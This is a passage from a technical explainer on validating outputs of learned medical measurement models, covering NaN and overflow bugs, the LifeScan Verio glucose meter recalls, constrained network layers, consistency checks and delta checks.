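The raw data fit this pattern less neatly. On the ward, the median response time was shortest after 80 or more alarms, at 8.3 minutes, but the late responses were slower. Nurses responded to 90% of new alarms within 25 minutes after 0 to 29 alarms, and within 64 minutes after 80 or more. The top group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms. The study was also too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse with very sick patients may have both more alarms and less time to answer them.

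A later study by the same group did adjust for such factors. It covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 called for action. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of recent alarms that needed no action no longer affected response times. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to others in 10.4 minutes. They responded in 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that required intervention, and in 10.7 minutes if not. The researchers suggest that nurses use cues like these to judge whether an alarm is likely to be life-threatening.

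The second study is stronger, but it took place only on a medical unit, so it doesn't rule out an effect in intensive care. It also doesn't show that false alarms are harmless, because nurses who have worked for years with alarms that almost never matter may respond slowly to all of them, however many went off in the last two hours. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review of 13 articles by Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, lists poorer work performance and risks to patients among the effects of alarms.

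A fetal scanner would produce far fewer warnings than these monitors. With limits at ±3 SD and one gross error in 1,000 scans, about 37 in 10,000 scans of healthy fetuses would trigger a warning. A sonographer who does 20 scans a day would see one roughly every three working weeks. False warnings are a greater risk with a device that measures continuously. At one reading per second, it takes 86,400 readings a day, so even one false warning in 10,000 readings means eight or nine a day for each patient. Since nurses' responses varied so much by type of alarm, a message about a failed measurement should at least look different from one about an unusual patient.

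### The check in code

The following pseudo-code withholds values beyond the hard limits, which are the physical and instrument limits, and adds a warning to values beyond the usual ones:

```
check(y, hard_lo, hard_hi, usual_lo, usual_hi):

    if not (y >= hard_lo and y <= hard_hi):
        log y, the limits and "failed"
        return no number, "Measurement failed. Measure by hand."

    if not (y >= usual_lo and y <= usual_hi):
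        log y, the limits and "unusual"
        return y, "Unusual for this age. Check outline and dates."

    log y, the limits and "passed"
    return y, no message
```

For the fetus at 33 weeks, the hard limits could be 0 and 472 mm. The upper limit is the circumference of the largest ellipse that fits in a view of 160 by 140 mm. The usual limits are 252 and 351 mm. The code withholds values of 1,450 mm and −50 mm, shows 460 mm with a warning, and shows 300 mm without one.

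The odd-looking "if not" is there to stop NaN, the "not a number" result of a failed calculation. Many programmers would write the first test like this instead:

```
    if y < hard_lo or y > hard_hi:
        reject
```

For ordinary numbers, the two versions do the same thing, but only the first stops NaN, because every size comparison with NaN is false. A programmer who tidies the first version could easily turn it into the second without noticing the difference. Some compilers also have a "fast math" setting that assumes NaN never occurs, which lets them swap one version for the other or remove an explicit test for NaN. Developers should therefore feed NaN to the finished program, compiled with the same settings as the device's software.

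The limits can also be NaN. The growth standard's equation for average head size contains the term w²·ln w, where w is the age in weeks. If the age is missing and the software has stored it as 0, the computer multiplies zero by minus infinity, which gives NaN and makes both usual limits NaN. The pseudo-code above would then show a warning with every value for that patient, while the "reject if outside" version would never warn.

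Clamping code can turn NaN into a normal-looking measurement. In the programming language C, the functions fmin and fmax return the smaller and the larger of two numbers, and if one of the two is NaN they return the other. A common way to clamp a value is

```
    fmin(fmax(y, lo), hi)
```

If y is NaN, fmax returns lo, and fmin then returns lo too. With the limits for 33 weeks, a failed calculation would appear on the screen as a head circumference of 252 mm, with no error message. If the programmer nests the functions the other way round, as fmax(fmin(y, hi), lo), the result is the upper limit of 351 mm, also with no error message.

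### Wrong units and numbers that don't fit

Glucose meters use mg/dL in some countries and mmol/L in others, and 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. If a wrapper has limits of 20 and 600 mg/dL but receives values in mmol/L, it will reject a normal reading of 5, which someone will soon notice. But it will pass a reading of 25, which is 450 mg/dL, and the device will show it as a dangerously low 25 mg/dL. To prevent this, the software can store the unit with every value and block comparisons between values with different units.

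A unit fault after the check is harder to catch. NS Medical Devices reported on 606 TRUEbalance and TRUEtrack meters in the United States that the factory had set to mmol/L instead of mg/dL. The measurement in such a meter can be correct, so no range check would flag it. But a user who doesn't notice the unit may think their glucose is lower than it is.

Overflow happens when a number is too big for the space the software has set aside for it. Suppose the software stores lengths in hundredths of a millimetre as 16-bit whole numbers, which run from 0 to 65,535. The longest length that fits is 655.35 mm. An output of 1,450 mm is 145,000 hundredths, and 16 bits keep only the remainder after division by 65,536. That remainder is 13,928, so the stored length is 139.28 mm, about the size of an average head at 17 weeks. If the wrapper checks the stored length against the range for all ages, 70 to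 399 mm, it passes the value. The wrapper therefore has to check the model's output before the software converts it.

### The OneTouch Verio recall

In March 2013, LifeScan recalled three models of glucose meter because they failed at readings of 1,024 mg/dL and above, each in a different way. None of them contained a learned model, but all three were meant to perform the kind of check a wrapper does, by warning the user of extremely high glucose when a reading exceeded 600 mg/dL.

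The Verio IQ switched itself off without showing a result or saving it to memory, according to Health Canada's *OneTouch Verio IQ Blood Glucose Meter* (2013). When the user turned it back on, it started in set-up mode, and the user had to enter the date and time before testing again. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *LifeScan, Inc., OneTouch Verio IQ Blood Glucose Meter* (2013) reports that the meter shut down again if the glucose was still at least 1,024 mg/dL. The user therefore got neither a reading nor a message when they needed immediate medical attention. In its public statement, LifeScan (2013) told owners that they could keep testing until a replacement arrived, provided they knew that an unexpected shutdown could be a sign of extremely high glucose.

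The Verio Pro displayed and stored the wrong glucose value because it subtracted 1,024 mg/dL (56.8 mmol/L) from the result, according to LifeScan's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2013). In the company's example, a glucose level of 1,064 mg/dL appears as 40. A person who sees 40 will probably eat sugar, the opposite of what they need. A level of 1,100 would appear as 76, which is normal and gives no reason to act. The notice tells owners to stop using the meter immediately.

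The third model, the Verio Pro+, was for health professionals only. It displayed the correct warning but stored a result 1,024 mg/dL too low, so checking only the screen would have missed the fault. A nurse who saw the warning would have known about the emergency, but a doctor who read the log later would have found a low or normal value.

The recall covered nearly two million meters worldwide, about 1.2 million of them Verio IQs. LifeScan estimated that about 90,000 people in the United States were actively using the Verio IQ, and it described glucose levels this high as a remote possibility. It had received one report of a serious adverse event with the Verio Pro and had not determined whether the meter contributed. It knew of no injuries with the other two models. The FDA still put the Verio IQ recall in Class 1, its most serious category.

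The likely cause is overflow of a 10-bit number, although no regulator or company has confirmed this in its recall notice. Ten bits can hold the values 0 to 1,023, and the fault began at exactly 1,024. In binary, 1,100 is the eleven-digit number 10001001100. Dropping the first digit leaves 0001001100, or 76. A sensor that had reached its maximum would have stuck at one value instead of starting again from zero. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall OneTouch Verio IQ Blood Glucose Monitoring System* (2013) gives the cause only as "Software design". The British regulator's alert, reproduced in ICIJ's *Safety Alert Or Field Safety Notices for Lifescan OneTouch Verio Pro*, describes it as a "software fault".

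If overflow was the cause, the three models probably differed in where it happened. The Pro+ must have compared the full number with 600 before shortening it for the log, because its warning was correct. The Pro presumably shortened the number first. According to the British alert, the Verio Pro and Verio IQ could report results from 1.1 to 33.3 mmol/L, or about 20 to 600 mg/dL. The subtraction brings every true level from 1,044 to 1,624 mg/dL into that range, so a later range check could not have caught the error. This does not explain why the Verio IQ switched off.

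The Verio IQ had been recalled for a similar problem a year earlier, in 2012. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall OneTouch Verio IQ Blood Glucose Monitoring System Kit* records that the meter turned itself off when a user opened a results log with 256 entries, or any multiple of 256. An 8-bit number can hold 0 to 255, so a count of 256 would come out as zero. That fault was in a different part of the software, but it also suggests that the programmers used number types too small for the values they had to hold.

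Abbott's FreeStyle InsuLinx meter had the same fault as the Verio Pro. It subtracted 56.8 mmol/L from any reading at or above that level, so it displayed and stored 59.1 mmol/L as 2.3 mmol/L. According to the TGA, Australia's medical device regulator, Abbott corrected this with a software update that owners could install themselves.

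## Building the limits into the model itself

Developers can end a regression network with a step that squeezes its weighted sum into the allowed range, instead of checking the sum from outside the network. The model then cannot return an impossible length for any image, so an outside range check would never reject its output.

### The scaled sigmoid

The simplest version of this step is

y = a + (b − a)·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

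Here z is the weighted sum, and a and b are the lower and upper limits. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which the formula scales to the range between the limits. With a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 472 mm (the ellipse cap from the earlier example), a sum of 0 gives 236 mm, a sum of 1 gives 345 mm, and a sum of 10 gives 471.98 mm. Raising the sum from 10 to 1,000 adds only 0.02 mm.

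This flattening slows learning near the limits. During training, the size of each correction depends on the slope of y with respect to z, which is (b − a)·σ·(1 − σ). The slope is 0.25·(b − a) at the midpoint, where σ = 0.5, but only 0.0099·(b − a) at σ = 0.99, about 25 times smaller. If the model is 10 mm off in both places, plain gradient descent moves z about 25 times less near the limit. Since y also responds about 25 times less to z there, the measurement improves about 640 times less.

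How much this matters depends on how close the patients' values are to the limits. With limits of 0 and 472 mm, the slope stays above half its maximum for every head between 70 and 399 mm, the ±5 SD range across 14 to 40 weeks. At 460 mm, the size of the baby's head in the hydrocephalus case, the slope is a tenth of its maximum. With limits of 252 and 351 mm, the ±5 SD range at 33 weeks, the model could never return 460 mm, however many heads of that size were in the training set.

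Oxygen saturation is harder, because healthy readings lie close to the physical limit of 100%. At 98% the slope is 13 times smaller than at 50%, and the model can never return exactly 100%. A developer could set the formula's upper limit at 105% and clamp anything above 100% to 100%. The slope at 98% is then a quarter of its maximum.

The limits can also differ from scan to scan, but the software has to check that the lower limit a is smaller than the upper limit b. For example, if the recorded age is 40 weeks, the growth standard at −5 SD gives a lower limit of 269 mm. If the sonographer has also zoomed in to 70 by 70 mm, no ellipse in the image can have a circumference above 220 mm. No value satisfies both limits, but the formula still returns a number between 220 and 269 mm, which violates both.

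### ConstraintNet

Some devices return several numbers at once, such as the coordinates of a point in an image. In *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to such outputs with ConstraintNet, a design that keeps the output inside a convex polytope (a convex shape with flat sides, such as a triangle or a pyramid).

The network receives the image and a description of the polytope, for example the coordinates of its corners v₁ to v_M. It computes one number for each corner. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive weights p₁ to p_M that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the corners:

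y = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p_M·v_M

Such an average always lies inside the polytope, so the guarantee holds whatever the network has learned, even before training. For a single measurement, the polytope is the interval with the limits a and b as its corners, and the formula reduces to the scaled sigmoid.

The earlier layers also need the limits as input. Equal weights give 236 mm with limits of 0 and 472 mm, but 301.5 mm with limits of 252 and 351 mm, so the network must produce different weights to give the same measurement for the same head. To train for this, Brosowsky and colleagues draw a random polytope around the correct answer each time they use a training example, and it serves as the limits. The network is thus trained to give the same answer for the same image under many different limits.

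The paper demonstrates the design on photographs of faces, in which a network locates the nose and both eyes. The rules require all three points to lie in a box around the face, the eyes to be above the nose, and the left eye to be to the left of the right one. A second application limits the acceleration an adaptive cruise control can request, so that the car can always brake in time. The paper gives no accuracy figures for either application, so it shows how to build such a network but not how well such a network measures.

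It also points out that the rules about the eyes can be wrong if the image is rotated. ConstraintNet would then always return a wrong answer. The constraints can also be wrong if a second network supplies the polytope, which the paper allows. If that network draws the box around the mother's bladder, ConstraintNet will place the skull there.

### Safe Predictors

Other rules apply only to some inputs, such as "up to 20 weeks, the head circumference is at most 210 mm". Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, handle them by combining several predictors. For this one rule, the developer needs a predictor G₁ that can never exceed 210 mm, for example because it ends in a scaled sigmoid, and a predictor G₀ without that limit. The released measurement is

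F(x) = s(x)·G₀(x) + (1 − s(x))·G₁(x)

The function s is 0 wherever the rule applies and rises towards 1 as the input moves away from that region. At 18 weeks s is 0, so the result comes from G₁ alone and cannot exceed 210 mm. At 21 weeks s might be 0.3. If G₀ then returns 190 mm and G₁ returns 180 mm, the result is 183 mm. The gradual change in s prevents a jump in the measurement when the fetus passes 20 weeks.

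With more rules, the developer needs a predictor for every combination that can apply at once. Three rules can require eight predictors, and ten can require 1,024. Mell and colleagues expect far fewer in practice because many combinations never occur. The predictors can also share their early layers. The proof also requires each rule's set of allowed values to be convex, because otherwise the average of two allowed values might not be allowed.

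Mell and colleagues tested the method on VerticalCAS, a simplified version of a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The network scores nine possible instructions and issues the one with the highest score. An instruction must not win if it would leave no later way of preventing a near-collision. They trained networks on two datasets:

| Previous instruction | Network | Accuracy | Rule violations |
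|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Standard | 96.87% | 0.22% |
| Clear of conflict | Safe predictor | 96.69% | 0.00% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Standard | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Safe predictor | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The guarantee therefore barely reduced accuracy, but the test used only part of the VerticalCAS data and a simplified, convex version of the rule.

### Projection layers

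Most hard-constraint networks from 2025 and 2026 instead compute an unrestricted output and then move it to the nearest point in the allowed set. This projection is the same as clamping when the output is a single number, but it can change every number when there are several. If a network returns a head width of 100 mm and a length of 94 mm, but the width cannot exceed the length, the nearest allowed pair is 97 mm for both. The projection is part of the model during training, so the network learns from the corrected output.

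Finding the nearest point can take many calculation steps. HardNet, by Min and Azizan, avoids this with a direct formula for limits that are linear in the outputs. According to *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), HardNet moves the output parallel to the boundaries of the limits the output already satisfies, so that correcting one violation does not cause another. But the formula allows no more two-sided limits than there are outputs. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the corrected output can fall outside the allowed set if one limit is a combination of others.

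Zhao and colleagues' layer works for any number of linear limits. For every relevant combination of limits, it computes a point where the output would meet them exactly. It then discards the points that break another limit and keeps the one closest to the original output. With ten limits, the number of combinations rises from 55 for two outputs to 1,023 for ten. Zhao and colleagues report no violations and a mean squared error 73% lower than that of a network trained with a penalty.

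*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses a step-by-step calculation that can also handle curved limits, provided that the allowed set is convex. It splits the allowed set into two simpler sets and alternates between them, typically for 50 rounds. The result gets as close to the true projection as the developer likes, but after a finite number of rounds it can still be slightly outside an upper or lower limit. In their experiments, Grontas and colleagues accepted violations of up to 0.001.

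On a workstation with a powerful graphics card, Pinet solved an optimisation problem with 100 unknowns in 5.6 milliseconds, against 33 for a conventional solver. With 1,000 unknowns, the times were 6.3 milliseconds and 10 seconds. DC3, a learned method from 2021, needed only 1.6 milliseconds for the larger problem but broke the limits by unacceptable amounts. On small convex problems, Pinet was slower, taking 5.5 milliseconds against 0.6 for a conventional solver set up for repeated use. A device that projects five fetal measurements solves a problem of this easier kind.

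Training with the projection in place also improved the results. In one test, the solutions were on average 0.2% worse than the best possible. A network trained with penalties and given the projection only afterwards met the limits equally well, but its solutions were on average 2.2% worse than the best possible.

However, projection has a weakness similar to the sigmoid's. If the upper limit is 472 mm and the network computes 1,450 mm, a small change to 1,449 mm leaves the projected value at 472 mm. The slope is exactly zero, so the network learns nothing from the example. With several outputs, the network loses only the part of the learning signal in directions where the projection cancels any change.

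Schneider and Kuhn (2026) avoid this in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* by choosing a fixed point well inside the allowed set and pulling every output towards it. An output far outside the set ends up just inside the limit, and one even further out ends up slightly closer to the limit, so the slope never becomes exactly zero. They compared several layers on two tasks. In one, the network divides money among 11 investments, and the Sharpe ratio measures the return relative to the risk. In the other, it distributes vehicles over 150 zones of a city.

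| Layer | Sharpe ratio | Time per run | Ride demand served | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-point projection | 0.44 | 5.81 ms | 72% | 10.65 ms |
| HardNet | 0.46 | 6.87 ms | 84% | 13.57 ms |
| RAYEN (2023), which moves outputs straight to the boundary | 0.60 | 0.68 ms | 84% | 0.79 ms |
| Soft-radial projection | 0.70 | 0.76 ms | 84% | 0.89 ms |

The Sharpe ratios varied a lot between repeated runs, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.21, and three of the four layers did equally well in the second task, so the clearest result is the difference in speed. Schneider and Kuhn's layer cannot be added to a finished model because it changes correct values too. If it moves values 10% of the way toward a fixed point of 300 mm, an output of 320 mm becomes 318 mm, and the network can learn to compensate only through training.

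Limits that are neither linear nor convex are harder to enforce. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) approximates curved limits by straight ones and repeats the correction until the violation is as small as required, which works under certain mathematical conditions. *ShardNet* (2026) covers allowed sets that consist of separate pieces, such as the readings of a bladder scanner that may report either 0 ml or a volume between 20 and 1,000 ml. For every input, at least one of the pieces must contain a value.

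### Inside or outside

An outside wrapper works with any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about programs that correct the commands of neural controllers. Such a program is often the only option if retraining is too expensive or the vendor does not give access to the network, as when a hospital wants to check measurements from several manufacturers. Building a limit into the model usually means changing the network and retraining it. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) describes an exception, a correction layer that is added to an already trained classifier (a network that chooses between categories) and takes 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds per run.

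If a limit changes, an engineer can edit the outside wrapper and retest the software. A model with a scaled sigmoid needs retraining, because the limits affect every output. Suppose such a model, with limits of 70 and 399 mm, returns 300 mm for a healthy head. If someone changes the limits to 0 and 472 mm without retraining, the model returns 330 mm for the same image. ConstraintNet avoids this problem as long as the new limits resemble those used in training. A projection layer doesn't change outputs that satisfy both the old and new limits, but a network trained with it may depend on the old limits.

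The evidence on accuracy favours building the limits in, but it comes mostly from tasks unlike measurement. When a network divides money or distributes vehicles, the limits determine which decision is best, so it helps to include them in training. A head's circumference, however, doesn't depend on the limits. If the limits are wide, a sigmoid or projection will probably make little difference to accuracy on ordinary scans, and an outside wrapper will make none, since it passes those values unchanged. If the limits are tight, the built-in version is worse for unusual patients. For a head that measures 460 mm, an outside wrapper can show the correct reading with a warning, while a model limited to 351 mm must return a wrong number.

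The biggest difference is that built-in limits can hide failures. If an ordinary network mistakes the bladder for the head and returns 1,450 mm, the wrapper rejects the value and logs it. A network with a built-in limit of 351 mm might return 350 mm for the same image, and nobody would notice. The manufacturer also can't use the rejection count to detect problems, because it is always zero when the limits are built in. With an ordinary network, if rejections rise from 10 to 50 per 10,000 scans after a hospital buys new scanners, the model is probably less accurate on their images.

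Brosowsky and colleagues argue for building a network that can only produce safe outputs, instead of monitoring it and intervening. Leino and colleagues make a similar case for unmanned aircraft, whose software cannot simply stop with an error message. These arguments are convincing for a controller, which must issue some command at every moment and for which any command within the limits is safe. But a measurement within the limits can still be wrong and do harm, as with clamping, and a measuring device has the option of showing no number.

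Developers can recover some of the warning signal by logging the value from before the final layer. In a projection layer, this value is the uncorrected output, and its distance from the allowed set shows how far the network went wrong. In a scaled sigmoid, it is the sum z. With limits of 252 and 351 mm, a z above 4.6 puts the output within 1 mm of the upper limit. That should almost never happen with a healthy fetus, so the device could treat it as a failed measurement.

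For a single number, an outside wrapper is usually enough. Adding built-in limits makes sense when a model returns several measurements that have to fit together, or when another program needs a valid number at every moment. The built-in limits should be wider than the wrapper's so that a failed measurement can still trigger a warning. For example, the model might be able to return anything from 0 to 472 mm, while the wrapper flags values outside 252 to 351 mm. The wrapper also catches faults that the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover. If the sum z is NaN, for example, the sigmoid returns NaN.

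## Limits that tie several values together

Two values can each be possible alone but impossible together. Suppose a learned model measures the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and returns a volume of 100 ml when full and 120 ml after contraction. Some patients' ventricles hold 100 ml when full, and an enlarged, failing ventricle can still hold 120 ml after contracting. But a ventricle can't hold more blood after contracting than it did when full. A wrapper that only checks each volume against its own range would accept both numbers, so it also needs a rule that compares them.

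### Ejection fraction

Cardiologists use the two volumes to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of the blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume

Ejection fraction, the share of blood a ventricle pumps out with each beat, is usually above 50% in healthy people. If a model estimates the ventricle's volume as 100 mL when full and 120 mL when contracted, the ejection fraction is (100 − 120) / 100, or −20%. A wrapper that requires the contracted volume to be no larger than the full one will block these estimates.

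The wrapper could then repair the pair by projection, which replaces it with the nearest pair that satisfies the rule. That pair is 110 and 110 ml, which gives an ejection fraction of 0%. If the true volumes are 100 and 60 ml, the true ejection fraction is 40%. The repair has raised the correct volume from 100 to 110 ml and left the other one 50 ml too high.

The repaired pair is closer to the true volumes, at a distance of 51 ml instead of 60. But an ejection fraction of −20% is obviously a fault, whereas 0% means that the heart is pumping no blood. A doctor talking to the patient would doubt a reading of 0% too, so the engineers might require an ejection fraction of at least 10%. The nearest pair is then 114.9 and 103.4 ml, and the device reports exactly 10%, a believable sign of severe heart failure. Projection always moves a rejected pair to the edge of the allowed set, so the device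 reports whatever minimum the engineers chose. It should instead withhold the ejection fraction and ask the user to check both outlines.

The rule catches errors more easily when the two volumes are close. *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms* describes EchoNet, a heart ultrasound model with an average error of 20.5 ml for the full volume and 13.3 ml for the contracted one. Suppose it underestimates the full volume and overestimates the contracted one by these amounts. For a weak heart with true volumes of 150 and 120 ml, it would report 129.5 and 133.3 ml, which the wrapper rejects because the contracted volume is larger. For a healthy heart with true volumes of 120 and 50 ml, it would report 99.5 and 63.3 ml. The wrapper passes this pair, although it gives an ejection fraction of 36% instead of 58%. Refusals will therefore be most common in patients with weak hearts, for whom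 the measurement matters most.

EchoNet was more accurate when it predicted the ejection fraction directly than when the researchers calculated it from the predicted volumes. A device could do both and compare the results. If the model returns volumes of 100 ml and 60 ml and an ejection fraction of 70%, at least one number is wrong, because the volumes give 40%. But the comparison needs a generous tolerance. If the true volumes are 100 ml and 60 ml, an error of 20.5 ml in the full volume alone lowers the calculated ejection fraction from 40% to 25% or raises it to 50%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the wrapper would often reject a good direct prediction because a predicted volume was inaccurate.

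### Other exact relations

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records voltages between electrodes on the body. Three of its signals, called leads, use the left arm (LA), the right arm (RA) and the left leg (LL):

I = LA − RA

II = LL − RA

III = LL − LA

Adding leads I and III cancels the left-arm voltage and leaves LL − RA. Lead I plus lead III therefore equals lead II at every moment in every patient. *Constructing Adult Zebrafish Einthoven's Triangle to Define Electrical Heart Axes* calls this Einthoven's law.

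Einthoven's law, which requires leads I and III to sum to lead II, exposes errors that affect the leads separately. If three networks each remove the noise from one lead and return 0.5 mV for lead I, 0.4 mV for lead III and 1.2 mV for lead II, leads I and III sum to 0.3 mV less than lead II. The wrapper can detect this mismatch but cannot identify which lead is wrong.

The check does not detect faults at the electrodes. A poor contact that adds 0.3 mV to the left-arm voltage raises lead I and lowers lead III by the same amount, so their sum does not change. The check also misses swapped cables. According to the equations in *False Alarm Reduction in Self-Care by Personalized Automatic Detection*, exchanging the two arm electrodes reverses the sign of lead I and makes lead II show what lead III should. Correct readings of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 mV for leads I, II and III become −0.5, 0.4 and 0.9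 mV, so leads I and III still add up to lead II (−0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4).

Many devices cannot use the check at all, because they use the law to calculate one of the leads, and the result always satisfies it. The wearable recorder in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* measures leads I and II and subtracts lead I from lead II to get lead III. The same problem can arise when a model generates some of the leads. *Classification feasibility test on multi-lead electrocardiography signals generated from single-lead electrocardiography signals* tests a model that generates the missing leads from lead I, and in some versions combines the recorded lead I with one generated lead in Einthoven's formulas. If the generated lead II is 0.3 mV too high, the calculated lead III is also 0.3 mV too high, and the check misses the error because the three leads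 still satisfy the law.

Systolic, mean and diastolic blood pressure are linked by an ordering rather than an equation. The diastolic pressure is the lowest of each heartbeat and the systolic pressure is the highest, so the mean has to lie between them. If a network estimates the three separately and returns a systolic pressure of 118 and a diastolic of 122 mmHg, the wrapper can reject them. It can also detect when software writes the mean into the systolic field. However, an error that shifts all three values equally preserves their order, so the wrapper misses it. For example, a pressure sensor mounted 13 cm too low adds about 10 mmHg to every value and turns 120/80 with a mean of 93 into 130/90 with a mean of 103.

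For fetal heads, the relation is geometric. The circumference of an ellipse is at least π times its shorter diameter, so a head 88 mm wide must measure at least 276 mm around. A circumference of 260 mm at 33 weeks is within the growth standard's limits at ±5 SD, but it is too small for a head of that width. This check, too, cannot detect a wrong pixel scale.

### Comparing a reading with the previous one

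Hospital laboratories have long compared each result with the same patient's previous one, which they call a delta check. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 to find misidentified specimens. If a nurse labels one patient's blood with another's name, every value may be normal, but the change since last week may be too large to have occurred in one person.

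In *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021) calculated limits for 19 blood measurements at a hospital in Barcelona. They set the limits for each measurement at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the percentage changes between consecutive results from the same patient. They then tested the limits on 43 laboratory reports known to contain errors.

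Limits set this way flag one change in ten by definition, and nearly all of those changes are real. If each patient had 13 measurements that varied independently, about 75% of patients would have at least one flagged result (1 − 0.9¹³), which is more than a laboratory could realistically investigate. The true share is lower because blood values tend to change together.

A delta check catches more mix-ups with some measurements than with others. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, uses the index of individuality, which is the variation within one person divided by the variation between people. If the index is low, each patient's values stay close to that patient's usual level, so a result from someone else's blood is easier to notice. The recommendations list the average volume of red blood cells as a suitable measurement.

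A simple calculation of the effect's size assumes that values follow a normal distribution and that the wrong sample comes from a random other patient. The limits are either the 5th and 95th percentiles or ±3 SD of one person's changes.

| Limits | Correct results flagged, per 10,000 | Mix-ups caught if the index is 0.2 | Mix-ups caught if the index is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 1,000 | 75% | 24% |
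| ±3 SD | 27 | 56% | 3% |

Suppose that 10 samples in 10,000 carry the wrong name and the index is 0.2. The narrow limits then raise about 1,000 alarms and catch seven or eight of the mislabelled samples, while the wide limits raise about 33 alarms and catch five or six. Most laboratories would do better with the wide limits. If the index is 1, neither set of limits is much use.

Real patients would trigger more alarms than calculated, because illness and treatment change their blood. *Post-analytical laboratory work* notes that a large change can mean either a problem with the sample or a significant change in the patient's condition. Newer Croatian guidance, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, recommends delta checks only for frequently ordered tests with a low index. It says that swapped samples and dilution by intravenous fluids are still the most common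 sample errors the checks find.

A measuring device with a learned model can use the same method. Suppose a fetal head measures 250 mm at 28 weeks and the model returns 340 mm at 33 weeks. Both values lie within ±5 SD for their week, but the head would have grown 90 mm in five weeks, against an average of 41 mm. The model may have failed, the sonographer may have opened the wrong patient's record, or the fetus may have hydrocephalus. The earlier measurement may also be wrong, so that the check flags a correct value. Even a shrinking head can be real, as in the hydrocephalus case where doctors drained the fluid. A failed delta check should therefore produce a warning and leave the value on the screen.

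Delta checks are poor at finding errors that affect every reading. If a software update makes all measurements 15% too high, a patient's first reading after the update may fail the check, but the next is compared with a reading that is also 15% too high. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* addresses this by tracking the percentage of patients who fail. The researchers divided 5,484 results of creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, into 55 batches and added a 15% error to each batch. Their system raises an alarm if the percentage exceeds its limits at least three times in a row. A manufacturer could monitor a learned model in the same way after an update, while many patients still have a reading from before the update for comparison.

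### Anatomical guarantees for heart outlines

When a network outlines an organ, it labels every pixel, and a wrapper can check whether the labels form a possible organ. In an MRI slice across the heart, the left ventricle is a disc inside a ring of muscle, and the right ventricle is attached to the outside of the ring. Networks sometimes produce two left ventricles or a ring with a gap.

*Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues, 2020) lists 16 criteria for slices across the heart. The ventricles and the muscle must have no holes in them or gaps between them, and each may appear only once. The right ventricle must touch the muscle, and the left ventricle must not touch the right ventricle or the background. None of the three may have a sharp dent, and the left ventricle and its ring of muscle must be roughly round. The paper lists 12 criteria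 for ultrasound images, which show the heart lengthwise. One of these rejects muscle that is too thin for the size of the ventricle.

Painchaud and colleagues set the thresholds on training images of healthy and diseased hearts so that no clinically relevant outline would fail. But some criteria are physiological limits that a rare patient can break. In a person born with a hole in the wall between the ventricles, the left ventricle really does touch the right one. Repairing the outline to meet the criteria would close the hole in it.

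The repair uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses a shape into 32 numbers (its code) and the other turns the code back into a shape. Painchaud and colleagues trained it on outlines drawn by experts. They then generated new codes at random and kept 4 million whose shapes met every criterion. If a segmentation network produces an invalid shape with the code z, the software finds the nearest valid code z′ and computes

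new code = z + α·(z′ − z)

With α = 1, the result is the stored valid shape. To change the original as little as possible, the software looks for the smallest α whose shape still passes. It starts at 0.5, moves to 0.25 if the shape passes or 0.75 if it fails, and stops after five steps. The guarantee comes from the hand-written criteria used to check the shapes, not from the autoencoder. When Painchaud and colleagues ran invalid shapes through the autoencoder alone, 12 to 182 MRI slices per method remained invalid.

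They tested the full procedure on 11 segmentation methods for MRI, with 1,076 slices, and 7 for ultrasound, with 2,000 images. Before the repair, 5% to 53% of the MRI slices and 0.5% to 5% of the ultrasound images had invalid outlines. Afterwards, only two invalid outlines remained, both from one ultrasound method. The table shows five of the methods. The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match with the expert's outline, and the last column gives the average error in the left ventricle's ejection fraction.

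| Method | Invalid images, before → after | Overlap score, before → after | Ejection fraction error in percentage points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zotti-2 (MRI) | 55 → 0 | 0.913 → 0.910 | 2.5 → 2.6 |
| Isensee (MRI) | 128 → 0 | 0.926 → 0.923 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Yang (MRI) | 572 → 0 | 0.800 → 0.752 | 6.2 → 9.1 |
| U-Net (ultrasound) | 84 → 0 | 0.921 → 0.923 | 5.4 → 5.7 |
| SRF (ultrasound) | 101 → 2 | 0.879 → 0.879 | 12.7 → 14.3 |

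Isensee's method has the best overlap score of all 11 MRI methods, but it produces more than twice as many invalid slices as Zotti-2. A good average score is therefore a poor indicator of how often a network outputs an anatomically impossible heart shape.

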